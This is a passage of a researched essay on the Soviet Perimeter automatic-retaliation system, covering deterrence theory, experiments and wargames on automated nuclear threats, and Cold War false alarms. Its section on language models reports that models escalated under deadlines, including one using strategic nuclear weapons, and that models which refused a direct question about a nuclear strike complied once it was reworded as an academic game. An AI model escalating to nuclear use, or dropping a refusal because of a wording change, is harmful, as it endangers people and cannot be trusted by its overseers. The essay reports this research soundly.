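### Kahn's machine and his list

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the American research institute RAND, took automatic retaliation to its extreme in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. He imagined a $10 billion device, buried thousands of feet underground, that would destroy all human life. A computer would receive signals from hundreds of sensors all over the United States and set off the device if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded there. A magazine later reprinted the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014).

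Kahn wanted to show where the usual thinking about deterrence led, not to recommend the machine. He judged it against six requirements for a deterrent. The first column below lists them as given by Wohlstetter (2010) in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of Kahn's writings.

| A deterrent should be | Kahn's Doomsday Machine | Perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening | Kills everyone on Earth | Launches whatever missiles have survived |
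| Inexorable | Yes, after the fifth explosion | Only if the leaders have armed it and the crew launches |
| Persuasive | Yes, if the enemy knows of it | No, because Moscow kept it secret |
| Cheap | $10 billion, by assumption | No published cost, but the rocket was an adapted missile |
| Not prone to accidents | Yes, apart from such things as coding errors | Off in peacetime, but at risk from a single explosion once armed |
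| Controllable | No | Yes, until the command rockets take off |

Kahn rejected his own machine because, if deterrence failed, it would kill too many people and nobody could intervene. He didn't think replacing the computer with human decision-makers would be enough, because no Western government would spend billions to give a few individuals such power over the whole world. This objection applies less to Perimeter's crew, who could launch only existing weapons that a few people in Moscow already controlled.

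Perimeter is closer to Kahn's hypothetical Homicide Pact Machine than to his Doomsday Machine. If one country attacked the other, the Homicide Pact Machine would automatically destroy both, but not everyone else. Kahn thought it had many of the Doomsday Machine's drawbacks in a milder form.

Making a deterrent inexorable conflicts with keeping it controllable, and the Soviet designers gave up some inexorability for more control. Wohlstetter reports that most of the people Kahn asked had a similar preference. They would rather have a system that was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack than an invulnerable one with a 1 per cent risk of starting a war by accident. Leaving Perimeter off in peacetime was a choice of that kind, since it would have been inactive during a surprise attack that came without a preceding crisis.

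Perimeter's failure to persuade is harder to explain as a compromise, because the Soviet Union could have announced the system without changing the rockets, the sensors or the crew's instructions.

### Explanations for the silence

In a comment reprinted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine*, Thompson gave three reasons for the secrecy: the Soviets were secretive about everything, they feared that the Americans would disable the system if they knew about it, and they had built it partly to deter themselves. Korobushin's interview suggests that the officers who planned Soviet nuclear forces may also not have been thinking in terms of deterrence at all.

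Habit explains much of the secrecy. The General Staff kept its most sensitive plans even from the rocket forces, so unsurprisingly it kept Perimeter from the diplomats too. Nobody had to make a decision to keep the system secret, whereas announcing it would have needed approval from the top.

But Soviet leaders could break their habit of secrecy when they saw an advantage in it. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, recounts a 1959 meeting between Nikita Khrushchev and the American diplomat Averell Harriman. Khrushchev said that if the Americans sent tanks to defend their position in Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues repeated the last word in chorus. Schelling suspected that Khrushchev might not have had any missiles capable of reaching Washington at the time. Khrushchev evidently thought an automatic response would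 frighten Americans. A quarter of a century later, his successors had a system that came much closer to being automatic, but they kept it secret.

Fear of sabotage or attack is a good reason to hide how the system worked. According to Blair, as cited by Cornwell, its nerve centre was in an underground bunker south of Moscow. If the system depended on that bunker and a few rockets, an attacker who knew where they were could have targeted them. Since the command rocket was meant to get past enemy jamming, its designers would have wanted to protect its radio frequencies too. The rules for granting launch authority were also worth hiding. An attacker who knew that the crew received it only when the links to the General Staff were dead might have tried to keep one link open or imitate it.

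Moscow could have announced that the system existed without saying where it was or how it worked. Even that would have carried some risk, because American analysts had already noticed the flights from Kapustin Yar, apparently without realising what they were for, and an announcement could have revealed their purpose.

Yarynich claimed that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, in which case only the Kremlin needed to know about it. Thompson found this the most interesting explanation. It explains how the system could have been useful while secret, but not why the Soviets kept it secret. The system would have reassured the General Secretary just as much if the Americans had known about it, and their knowing might also have discouraged an attack.

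Hines and colleagues asked Korobushin whether Soviet strategists had ever used the term "deterrence". He said the leadership might have had such a concept, but speaking as a military man, he said that "all of our calculations for force building" assumed launch on warning. Officers who think this way want to know whether a launch order will arrive in time and how many missiles it will launch. They see a command rocket as a backup radio channel, which an army doesn't normally publicise.

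But Korobushin also said that the planners had calculated how much destruction the United States would find unacceptable, and that the figure was 40 to 45 per cent of American GDP. The idea of unacceptable damage makes sense mainly as a way to influence a decision the enemy has not yet made. So Soviet planners were using at least one idea from deterrence, even if they did not call it deterrence.

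Launch on warning also can't explain why anyone wanted Perimeter's sensors. If the Soviet missiles had left before the American warheads arrived, nobody would have needed a system that waited for explosions. Somebody must have been planning for the failure of Korobushin's preferred strike or, if Podvig is right about Soviet policy, for the case the leadership thought most likely.

The Soviets probably kept Perimeter secret mostly out of habit and to protect how it worked. The officers in charge treated it as part of the communications system, and perhaps nobody with the authority to disclose it ever asked whether the Americans should know. No published document records such a discussion. If a Soviet leader did consider announcing the system and decided against it, his reasons might have been different.

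### Reluctant leaders and dead ones

Strangelove's complaint also assumes that Perimeter had the same purpose as a doomsday machine. Schelling was mostly concerned with a living leader who has made a threat and would rather not carry it out. In a passage that Wohlstetter quotes, Kahn wrote that if a president's anger faded long enough for him to think, he would see that revenge could not undo the damage and might make less sense than saving what was left.

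Perimeter did nothing to dispel doubts about whether Soviet leaders were willing to retaliate, since they could leave it off. Even when armed, it mattered only if they were dead or cut off. Hearing about it therefore gave an enemy no reason to reconsider unless he hoped to kill them before they could act, in which case the reason was very good.

Suppose a few American warheads hit a remote Soviet missile field and left Moscow untouched. Kahn's machine would retaliate after the fifth explosion even if both governments were desperate to stop, so it would deter an attacker who was counting on the Soviet leaders to lose their nerve. Perimeter would not give its crew the authority to launch, because the General Staff would still be in contact, and the attacker's gamble might succeed.

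Arming Perimeter did commit leaders to a small extent, because they gave up some control over what would happen if their communications failed while they were still alive. They also passed to the crew a decision to retaliate that a leader might have been reluctant to make. Schelling suggested that someone could make a threat through an agent who would be rewarded for carrying it out and would suffer none of the consequences. The officers in the bunker resembled such an agent, but it is hard to see what reward could have mattered to them after a nuclear attack.

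A government can partly commit itself to retaliate by making a public statement, without any machinery. On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack requiring "a full retaliatory response". Schelling thought the statement itself must have made such a response somewhat more likely, because officials would have taken it as policy in the atmosphere of the crisis. The Soviet leaders made no public promise about Perimeter, so they could have left it off in every crisis without anyone abroad accusing them of backing down.

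The Soviets may not have needed to promise retaliation. Schelling thought that a threat to defend one's own country is, as a first approximation, credible "even if unspoken", and that threats to defend allies and distant territories are harder to make credible. Few Americans doubted that the Soviet Union would want to retaliate for a nuclear attack on its soil. Its ability to do so after losing its leadership was less certain, and announcing Perimeter would have addressed only that doubt.

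Some invented numbers illustrate what an announcement might have achieved. An American planner in 1986 who has heard nothing about Perimeter thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the Soviets have something like it, a 50 per cent chance that it would be armed if they did, and an 80 per cent chance that it would then work. He therefore puts the chance that such a system would retaliate after a successful decapitation strike at 4 per cent. If Moscow announces the system and he believes the announcement, his estimate rises to 40 per cent, and if he is also sure that the system is armed, it rises to 80 per cent.

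Kahn argued that nations "may be better deterred by a small risk of utter destruction" than by the certainty of lesser damage. If so, even a 4 per cent risk might have been enough, and secrecy did little to weaken Soviet deterrence. A careful American planner could not have put the risk at zero, because there might have been a secret system, an officer with delegated authority or a submarine captain acting on old instructions.

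Persuading the Americans that the system was armed would have been more dangerous than telling them that it existed. Kahn warned against forces that look "trigger-happy", because almost all experts on the Soviet Union agreed that Moscow might strike if it believed it was pre-empting an American attack. Washington could have made the same mistake. If an American general had learned during a crisis that Moscow had just switched on its system for fighting without its leaders, he might have concluded that it was preparing a first strike, as Korobushin did about the United States because of its airborne command posts.

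### Blair's disclosure

Blair's article appeared in the *New York Times* in October 1993, a few days after President Yeltsin used tanks against his opponents in the Russian parliament. In his report, Cornwell linked the article to growing unease among American specialists about the true state of the Russian arsenal. He drew from it a new fear of an accident, because he understood Blair to mean that nobody in Russia could reverse a sensor's mistake, but he did not suggest that anyone felt more deterred.

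Most people forgot about Perimeter after it was made public. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Mertvaya Ruka. Perfect* (2009), Thompson notes that Blair and Yarynich had been writing about the system in books and newspapers since 1993, yet former top officials at the State Department and the White House said they had never heard of it. James Woolsey had been director of the CIA when Blair's article came out. When Thompson told him that the Soviet Union had built a doomsday device, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

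Schelling had noted in 1956 that a threat can be too large if the person threatened finds it "too awful to be real" and ignores it. Woolsey's reaction suggests that a Soviet announcement might have met with disbelief. But the lack of reaction to news of Perimeter after 1993 is poor evidence of what would have happened in 1985. By then the Cold War was over and the United States had little reason to plan a surprise attack on Moscow. The news also came from an American researcher relying on interviews. The Russian government, which could have made the threat persuasive, said nothing.

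### Medvedev and Trump in 2025

In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, was trading insults with President Trump, who told him to watch his words. Medvedev answered that Trump should remember how dangerous the legendary "Dead Hand" could be, according to the Bosnian newspaper Avaz (*Medvedev podsjetio Trampa na ruski sistem "Mrtva ruka"*). Trump then announced that he was moving two nuclear submarines because of Medvedev's remarks.

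Medvedev's remark is not evidence that Perimeter was armed, or even that it worked. He has no known role in operating it. Cole (2026) points out in *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* that Medvedev regularly threatens the West, while the Kremlin has sometimes played down Russian nuclear threats.

The remark also did not say what Trump must avoid doing, which Schelling would have required of a deterrent threat. Perimeter would answer a nuclear attack on Russia, which Trump had not threatened. Dagens' *Inside the secret system designed to launch nukes automatically* connects the remark with tensions over the war in Ukraine, a dispute in which a system for retaliating after the leadership's death had no obvious use. Readers who looked up Perimeter would have found conflicting descriptions. Avaz describes a system that launches every missile automatically, whereas Dagens mentions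 personnel in bunkers who check whether the conditions for launch have been met.

It is just as hard to tell from Trump's reply whether he took Perimeter seriously. He may have been answering the insult or showing that he would not be intimidated. American missile submarines patrol all the time, so the announcement probably mattered more than any change in their position. If he did send missile submarines closer to Russia, he reduced the warning its leaders would have of an attack. The Soviet leadership had built Perimeter partly because it expected too little warning.

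The name had apparently become famous. In 2009 former American officials had not heard of the system, but by 2025 Medvedev could mention the "Dead Hand" to an American president and expect him to understand. Medvedev brought it up for much the same reason Khrushchev had talked about his automatic rockets in 1959, to sound frightening in an argument about something else.

General Karakaev's 2011 interview came closer to a proper deterrent message, although far fewer people noticed it. As quoted in *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, he spoke of launchers that an ordinary order could not reach. A potential attacker could conclude from this that cutting Russia's communications might not prevent retaliation.

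## Experiments on automated nuclear threats

The Soviet Union never announced Perimeter, so the Cold War offers no example of how a government responds when a rival publicly gives a machine control over a nuclear launch. Two American political scientists, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, have tried to find out by describing such a threat to people in Britain and asking how their country should respond.

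Schwartz and Horowitz published their three experiments in *Delegating Destruction* (2026). An earlier version, *Out of the Loop* (2025), includes more of the numbers. Both apply Schelling's point about giving up a choice to cases where a computer controls the launch. The computer will launch regardless of the consequences unless someone has programmed it to take them into account.

### Three versions of a threat

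The scenario takes place in 2030. The war between Russia and Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend.

In the mildest version, Putin warns NATO not to attack Russian forces in Estonia with missiles or strike aircraft, and says Russian radars and satellites could detect such an attack. He does not mention nuclear weapons. In the second version, he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of an attack, and he would make the final decision himself. The last version contains the same nuclear threat, but a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, and Russia's artificial intelligence systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected the attack.

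In both nuclear versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that the system is on.

Schwartz and Horowitz presented the scenario to 800 British citizens in September 2023, to about 1,060 more in February 2024, and to 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. Everyone read the ambiguous warning first. Each member of the public then read one of the two nuclear threats, while the MPs read both in random order. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked its forces, and said whether Britain should join such an attack anyway. They also estimated the chance that Russia would use one by mistake even if NATO did not attack.

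### The public's answers

In the first study, automation raised participants' average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. It also made them somewhat more willing to give in. When a computer would decide, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin would decide. But support for defying the threat stayed between 42 and 47 per cent.

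Automation raised the estimated chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 points. Schwartz and Horowitz note that this could deter a leader from building such a system, or make the threat more effective because the other side fears an accident. In the 2025 version, they calculate that the automated threat's greater credibility accounts for just over a quarter of its effect on people's willingness to defy it. Fear of an accident may account for some of the rest.

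The sentence about a computer deciding "rather than Putin" was strongly worded, since a real system might let a person override the computer. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence and the matching one about Putin for the second study. Participants still saw the automated threat as more credible and more prone to accidents, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

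*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an article for a wider audience, puts the rise in credibility among the public at over 13 points. That figure may come from the second study, because the article also mentions a survey of over 1,000 citizens. If so, the effect on credibility did not depend on the stronger wording.

Putin could also gain a good deal from an explicit nuclear threat without automating it. After the ambiguous warning, 35 per cent of the first sample thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat. Support for defying him fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Some of this change may be because intelligence agencies confirmed the explicit threat but not the ambiguous one.

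### Members of Parliament

The MPs' answers matter more for policy but fit the theory less well. The averages below are from the 2025 version. A higher score in the second row means more opposition to defying Putin.

| | Ambiguous warning | Nuclear threat, human control | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying the threat (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
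| Estimated chance of accidental use | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation barely changed the MPs' estimate of the chance of nuclear use, and the small rise in their estimate of the accident risk was not statistically significant. Yet they were slightly less willing to defy the automated threat, by an average of 0.18 points on the seven-point scale. Schwartz and Horowitz also found that the share of MPs who supported defying Putin at all was about nine percentage points lower when the launch was automated.

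These two figures measure the same change. Nine per cent of 117 is ten or eleven MPs, and if each of them moved two steps along the scale while nobody else moved, the average would shift by 0.18. The nine-point change seems larger because a single step can take someone from supporting an attack to being undecided.

The statistical evidence for this change is fairly weak. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if automation had no effect, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05. In the 2025 version, Schwartz and Horowitz tested only for differences in the direction they had predicted, which halves the p-value but is legitimate because they had registered their predictions in advance. They report a p-value of about 0.04 for the shift on the seven-point scale, so a test for differences in either direction would give about 0.08.

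For the nine-point difference, they report a p-value of about 0.01 in 2025 and about 0.02 in the published article, which would fit a change to the stricter test. They also compared the two nuclear threats on three outcomes, and testing more outcomes makes it likelier that one will look significant by chance. A simple correction for this would lower the required p-value to about 0.017, which the published result narrowly misses.

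The small sample is a less likely explanation for the lack of an effect on credibility. The same MPs rated an explicit nuclear threat 3.6 points more credible than an ambiguous warning, a significant difference, so an effect of 12 points, like the one among the public, would almost certainly have shown up. The MPs read the milder wording, but so did the second public sample, which found the automated threat more credible.

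The MPs became a little more willing to give in without thinking a launch more likely, which fits poorly with the idea that automation works by making a threat believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer would decide, partly because nobody can bargain with it, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or the MPs may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make it easier to explain to voters why Britain had backed down. Both explanations are plausible, but the MPs were not asked how sure they were or what they would tell voters.

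In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes "meaningful but modest", which is a fair description of the results for the public. The evidence that automation had any effect on the MPs is much weaker.

### From Estonia to Perimeter

Schwartz and Horowitz describe the Soviet system as "fundamentally defensive", whereas the threat in their experiment protects a conquest. In the experiment, Putin would be using nuclear weapons first, in response to missiles and aircraft that might not be carrying any. People had good reason to doubt that he would do this, since Britain and its allies could retaliate, so there was a lot of room for a computer to make the threat more credible. Perimeter was meant for retaliation after a nuclear attack had already happened, when people had more reason to doubt Moscow's ability to retaliate than its willingness.

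The participants also knew about the system, because they heard Putin announce it and their own intelligence agencies told them it was on. Schwartz and Horowitz chose this design to compare both threats in a strong form, and they leave the effect of uncertainty to future research. In their 2026 article, they write that convincing an enemy would be hard in practice, because a state would not show anyone its source code and, if automated threats work, a state without such a system has a reason to claim that it has one. American leaders in 1985 had neither an announcement nor a confirmation, so the experiment cannot show how Perimeter affected them.

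The ordinary citizens in Schwartz and Horowitz's study took an automated nuclear threat more seriously, but they also thought it more likely to go wrong. If Americans had reacted the same way, announcing Perimeter might have discouraged a decapitation strike while adding to the fear of an accidental war. But Perimeter left the final decision to a crew of isolated officers, and Schwartz and Horowitz did not test a threat of that kind.

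*Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, describes crisis games that the institute ran in early 2023. The players had at least ten years of experience in national security. The organisers randomly varied what the players knew about how far a rival great power had built artificial intelligence into its security institutions, and this had no observable effect on their strategy. The games concerned such technology in general, so a specific threat of automatic launch might still have had an effect.

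All of these participants were on the side being threatened, but the argument is that Perimeter restrained its owners. A set of earlier wargames comes closer to the owners' situation.

### Teams that feared losing control of their weapons

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on games in which 580 players, including officers, officials, academics and students, faced a nuclear crisis in 115 teams. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had taken over a border region. In a second, more violent scenario, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

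The researchers randomly divided the teams into four groups. The first group learned that the enemy had a cyber weapon that would probably stop them from launching their nuclear weapons. The second group had such a weapon themselves. In the third group, both the team and the enemy had the weapon, and in the fourth, neither did.

Nobody used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21 per cent of the teams with a cyber weapon and a secure command system used them, as did 11 per cent of those with a cyber weapon and a vulnerable command system. None of the teams without a cyber weapon used them, even when their command system was vulnerable. Many players on those vulnerable teams said that the weakness had made them more restrained.

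This is weak evidence against the argument for restraint, which assumes that leaders are more tempted to launch now if they doubt they could retaliate later. These teams had good reason to doubt that, but the cyber weapon also threatened their ability to launch immediately. One player explained that the team did not think it would be able to launch at all. A leader who fears decapitation can still launch for the next few minutes but may be unable to afterwards.

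The games also included no missile warnings, real or false, for the players to judge. The players had about three hours for both scenarios and wrote their plans without a live opponent. The games therefore provide some evidence that a vulnerable command system does not automatically lead to a first strike, but they did not test the situation Thompson described, with a doubtful radar signal and minutes to decide.

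Many of the vulnerable teams responded much as the Soviet Union had, by giving launch authority to lower commanders in advance or planning to automate the launch. One team wrote that it would "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another told its commanders to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. A third planned to give every nuclear site automatic authority to launch if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

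These last two sets of instructions were more dangerous than Perimeter's, because they could start a nuclear war before any nuclear weapon had exploded. The second team's commanders might have started one over a network failure that looked like sabotage.

The players were also less secretive than Soviet leaders. The team that delegated authority to its commanders planned to tell the enemy, and the team with the automatic sites planned a public announcement. Schneider and colleagues report that teams saw such measures partly as a signal that would make the enemy less confident in its cyber weapon.

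The players could easily choose automation because they did not have to build it. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, a reprint of a 2023 magazine article, reports that players in many of Schneider's games wanted to automate launches completely but seldom explained precisely how. The Soviet General Staff had an actual design to consider and, if Surikov's account is true, rejected it. Players who had to specify the sensors and face the consequences of a false alarm might also have rejected automation.

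Automation might have calmed the teams that chose it. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that delegating or automating a launch can ease the pressure to strike first, while reducing safety and control. But because teams were not randomly assigned automation, those that wanted it may have been more frightened or aggressive to begin with. Comparing them with the other teams therefore could not show how automation affected their behaviour.

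In a later article, Schneider (2026) argues that the structure of a command network also matters. Highly centralised networks are efficient, but they can encourage an enemy to attack their central points. Complicated and entangled networks make an accident more likely. Perimeter was open to both dangers. By most accounts it concentrated launch authority in one bunker, and it added sensors and links that could fail.

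### Language models in simulated crises

Two studies from 2026 use language models, the kind of AI program behind modern chatbots, as the players. The studies are relevant here only because a state could replace a bunker crew with such a program.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident or an unauthorised act, and the other side could not tell that it was unintended.

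Payne found that when both sides' threats were highly credible, the conflict tended to speed up instead of stopping. If governments behaved like this, the certainty that Perimeter's designers wanted would have had drawbacks as well as benefits. But the models made a new choice each turn, so their threats did not bind them as arming an automatic system would. Payne also warns that such simulations are useful only if researchers check them against how people reason. A commentary in War on the Rocks cautions against concluding that artificial intelligence in military decision systems must create dangerous new paths to escalation.

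Deadlines made a great difference. GPT-5.2, for example, won none of its games without a time limit and 75 per cent of those with one. Payne describes it as apparently passive in open-ended crises but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline. Tests run only in slow crises would therefore be a poor guide to how such a program would behave in a fast one.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment with nine language models, in which a fictional country chooses how much pressure to put on a rival, up to a nuclear launch. The researchers varied only the wording of the instructions. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.

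A program that might refuse to launch is not obviously worse than a human crew, since Yarynich could not say whether he would have pushed the button. But officers in a bunker would have known that the launch was real. If a program's refusal depends on the wording of the question, its owner cannot rely on it either to retaliate or to hold back.

### How to test whether a guarantee makes leaders wait

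None of these studies tests the claim that guaranteed retaliation makes leaders more patient, although a test would not require secret documents or a real command system. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls on governments and other funders to support more experimental wargames about artificial intelligence and nuclear decisions, and the claim would be a suitable subject for one.

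The participants should be people with military or government experience, each playing a national leader. Before the crisis begins, the researchers would randomly assign them to one of three groups. They would tell the first group that if the leader dies before ordering retaliation, the chance of it happening is only 10 per cent. In the second group, a bunker crew would raise that chance to 90 per cent, and in the third, an automatic system would do the same. Comparing the last two groups would show whether people trust officers more than an automatic system when both are equally reliable.

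The crisis would start with a dispute in which the leaders can compromise or escalate, because a guarantee of retaliation may make people bolder, and a study that began with the warning would miss that effect. A warning would then arrive, with evidence that puts the chance of a real attack at, for example, 70 per cent, and the leader would have five minutes to launch or wait. Leaders with a backup could also arm it. The researchers would repeat the warning with stronger and weaker evidence to find how strong it must be before each person launches.

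If a leader considers failing to retaliate as bad as starting a war by mistake, the earlier model predicts that at a 70 per cent chance of a real attack, he will launch without a backup and wait with one. Researchers would have to tell participants that an early launch could not destroy enemy weapons still at their bases, because the chance to destroy them would be a separate reason to launch early. They could tell another group the opposite to see how much of the backup's effect remains.

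If 30 per cent of the leaders without a backup launched and 15 per cent of those with one did, the researchers would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If they tested teams instead of individuals, they would need about 120 teams per group, more than Schneider and her colleagues gathered for their whole study.

The experiment might also fail because hardly anyone launches. In Schneider's games, only 9 per cent of teams used nuclear weapons even after an invasion. If leaders without a backup nearly always waited, a backup could not make them much more patient. That result would still suggest that Perimeter's designers worried about a temptation few leaders feel. However, people in a game may find it easier to wait than leaders who expect to die within minutes.

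Researchers can also tell participants that the backup works nine times out of ten, whereas a Soviet General Secretary would have had to rely on his generals' assurances. An experiment that left participants to judge the system's reliability might find a much smaller effect.

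## False alarms and the people who judged them

Nobody has published a record of Perimeter's operation, so it is not known how often its sensors made mistakes or whether anyone ever armed it. Much more is known about the early-warning systems that might have prompted leaders to arm it. These systems gave several false warnings of attack, and Perimeter's conditions are simple enough to work out what it should have done each time if it had been armed.

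### Petrov and the five missiles

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Oko early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight its computers reported a missile launch in the United States, and then four more. In fact, the satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, which draws on Petrov's interview with Hoffman, reports that he and his colleagues were in shock for 15 seconds. In less than five minutes he decided, largely by guesswork, that the alarm was false. He knew the satellite system had flaws, and he later explained that "when people start a war they don't start it with only five missiles."

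Physics Today adds that ground radar, which was more reliable, showed nothing unusual. The radar could confirm his guess later, but it can't have helped him in the first five minutes. By Korobushin's timetable, radar needed about 16 minutes from launch to confirm an attack from the United States, so at that point it would have shown nothing even if the missiles were real.

Accounts of what Petrov did next disagree. In one on the National Security Archive's website, another officer shouted at Petrov to stay calm and do his job, and Petrov decided not to notify his superiors. In the Sun Journal's version, Petrov shouted at his staff to sit down and get back to work, then called his superiors to report a false alarm. The difference matters less because the alert had already gone to the General Staff automatically, and Petrov could only add his opinion of it.

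He was certain that nobody would have contradicted him if he had reported a real attack. Even so, a launch would have required several more steps, including reaching Andropov, who was seriously ill. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a study of East German intelligence files by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, reports that a senior KGB officer said that month that Andropov was officially on holiday in the south of the country. Andropov also had no nuclear briefcase, because Cheget did not enter service until 1985.

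If Podvig is right about Soviet procedure, the leaders would then have waited for explosions before retaliating, and none would have come. But if Blair is right that they were prepared to launch on warning, Petrov's guess may have prevented a war. Popular accounts such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Man Who Saved the World* lean towards the second view. The published evidence supports the more modest claim that he stopped a false alarm at an early stage in a very tense year.

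### Alarms in the United States and Norway

On 9 November 1979, test software simulating a Soviet attack reached the live warning display at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

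In the best-known version, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard by telephone that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He was about to call the president when he learned that other warning systems showed nothing. But notes by his military assistant, William Odom, published in 2020, suggest that Brzezinski may have confused two alarms, according to *On June 3, 1980, warning*, a post on an internet forum.

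On 3 June 1980, a fault in NORAD's routine messages falsely warned command posts that 2 and then 200 submarine missiles were coming. The messages normally gave the number of attacking missiles as 000, but some of the zeros had changed to twos. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip. Bomber crews started their engines, and some did so again when the error recurred three days later, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). Satellites and radars showed no attack, so commanders called off the alert.

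The Norwegian alarm came after the Cold War, on 25 January 1995, when Russian radar detected a rocket off Norway that resembled a Trident missile fired from an American submarine. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. This was the only one of these alarms to occur after Perimeter went on duty, and the system's original command rocket was still in service.

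None of the alarms involved a nuclear explosion, so if the leaders had armed Perimeter, it should have detected nothing and left launch authority with the General Staff. As Thompson's account suggests, the leaders could have waited until the missiles were due and found out whether the attack was real. The danger in these cases was that they would launch on warning instead.

But the 1979 alarm also shows how an automatic system might fail without an explosion. The false data came from software for testing the warning computers, and engineers presumably had to test Perimeter's sensors and communication checks too. If simulated explosions and a simulated loss of contact had entered the live system while it was armed, the crew would have received launch authority when there had been no attack. No source reports such an error or explains how the designers guarded against it.

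A false alarm on one side could also have led the other side to arm its system. After the June 1980 alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces go on alert and do the same. An unnamed official could only say he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. The American bombers had their engines running, so Soviet observers who noticed would have seen a real alert and mistaken only the reason for it.

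### A program that measured the danger

Keeping Perimeter switched off except during a crisis was a safeguard only if the leaders could judge a crisis well. From the late 1970s, one of their sources of information was a KGB computer program called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack".

*The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, used secret intelligence to describe the VRYAN program to the American president. VRYAN combined 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data into a score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60 and preferred 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

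The program measured how much stronger the United States was than the Soviet Union, not whether it intended to attack. Its analysts assumed that the Americans might attack if they became much stronger. If the American economy grew faster than the Soviet one, the score would fall and the danger would appear to rise, even if nobody in Washington had considered a first strike. The designers reportedly chose the data according to what they thought had been decisive in the Second World War.

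Most of the top Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, and the board suspected that this made a numerical answer appealing to them. It could not establish how much influence the program had, and found no evidence that the Politburo made contingency plans based on the score. Its report does contain a claim that the Soviet Union would attack within weeks of its score falling below 40, but censors have removed the claim's source.

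Operation RYaN, the related effort to find signs of a coming attack, had a different bias. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said that officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they doubted it. Their reports alarmed Moscow, which then asked for more. A 1984 catalogue listed 292 indicators, including activity in the White House car park. If each indicator looked suspicious 5 per cent of the time for innocent reasons (an invented figure), about 15 would look suspicious at any moment. A reader in Moscow who saw only those 15 would be more alarmed than one who also saw the 277 that looked normal.

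In Schaefer and colleagues' study, Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, finds no sign that the KGB or its East German partners ever worked out how to deal with false positives or how many indicators would mean an attack. NATO's arrangements for managing a crisis were meant to give warning of a Soviet attack, but the KGB and its partners decided that NATO could also use them to launch an attack of its own.

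Simon Miles disputes that any of this brought the two sides close to war. He uses Warsaw Pact archives in *The War Scare That Wasn't* to argue that RYaN was little more than a research project in November 1983 and remained so for years. Andropov told the East German security minister in 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but not willing to start one. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, dismissed RYaN as a source of regular reports that nobody was planning to bomb the Soviet Union in the next few days.

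Miles's evidence is a good reason not to conclude that RYaN nearly led to a nuclear strike. It is less informative about VRYAN's score, which, according to the American board, reached the Politburo once a month. Nobody has shown that the score would have influenced a decision to arm Perimeter. If it had, a mistaken score could have misled the officers in the bunker as well as the Kremlin. The officers would have known that the system was armed, and could reasonably have taken this as a sign that their leaders had good evidence of a coming attack.

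### One explosion near Moscow

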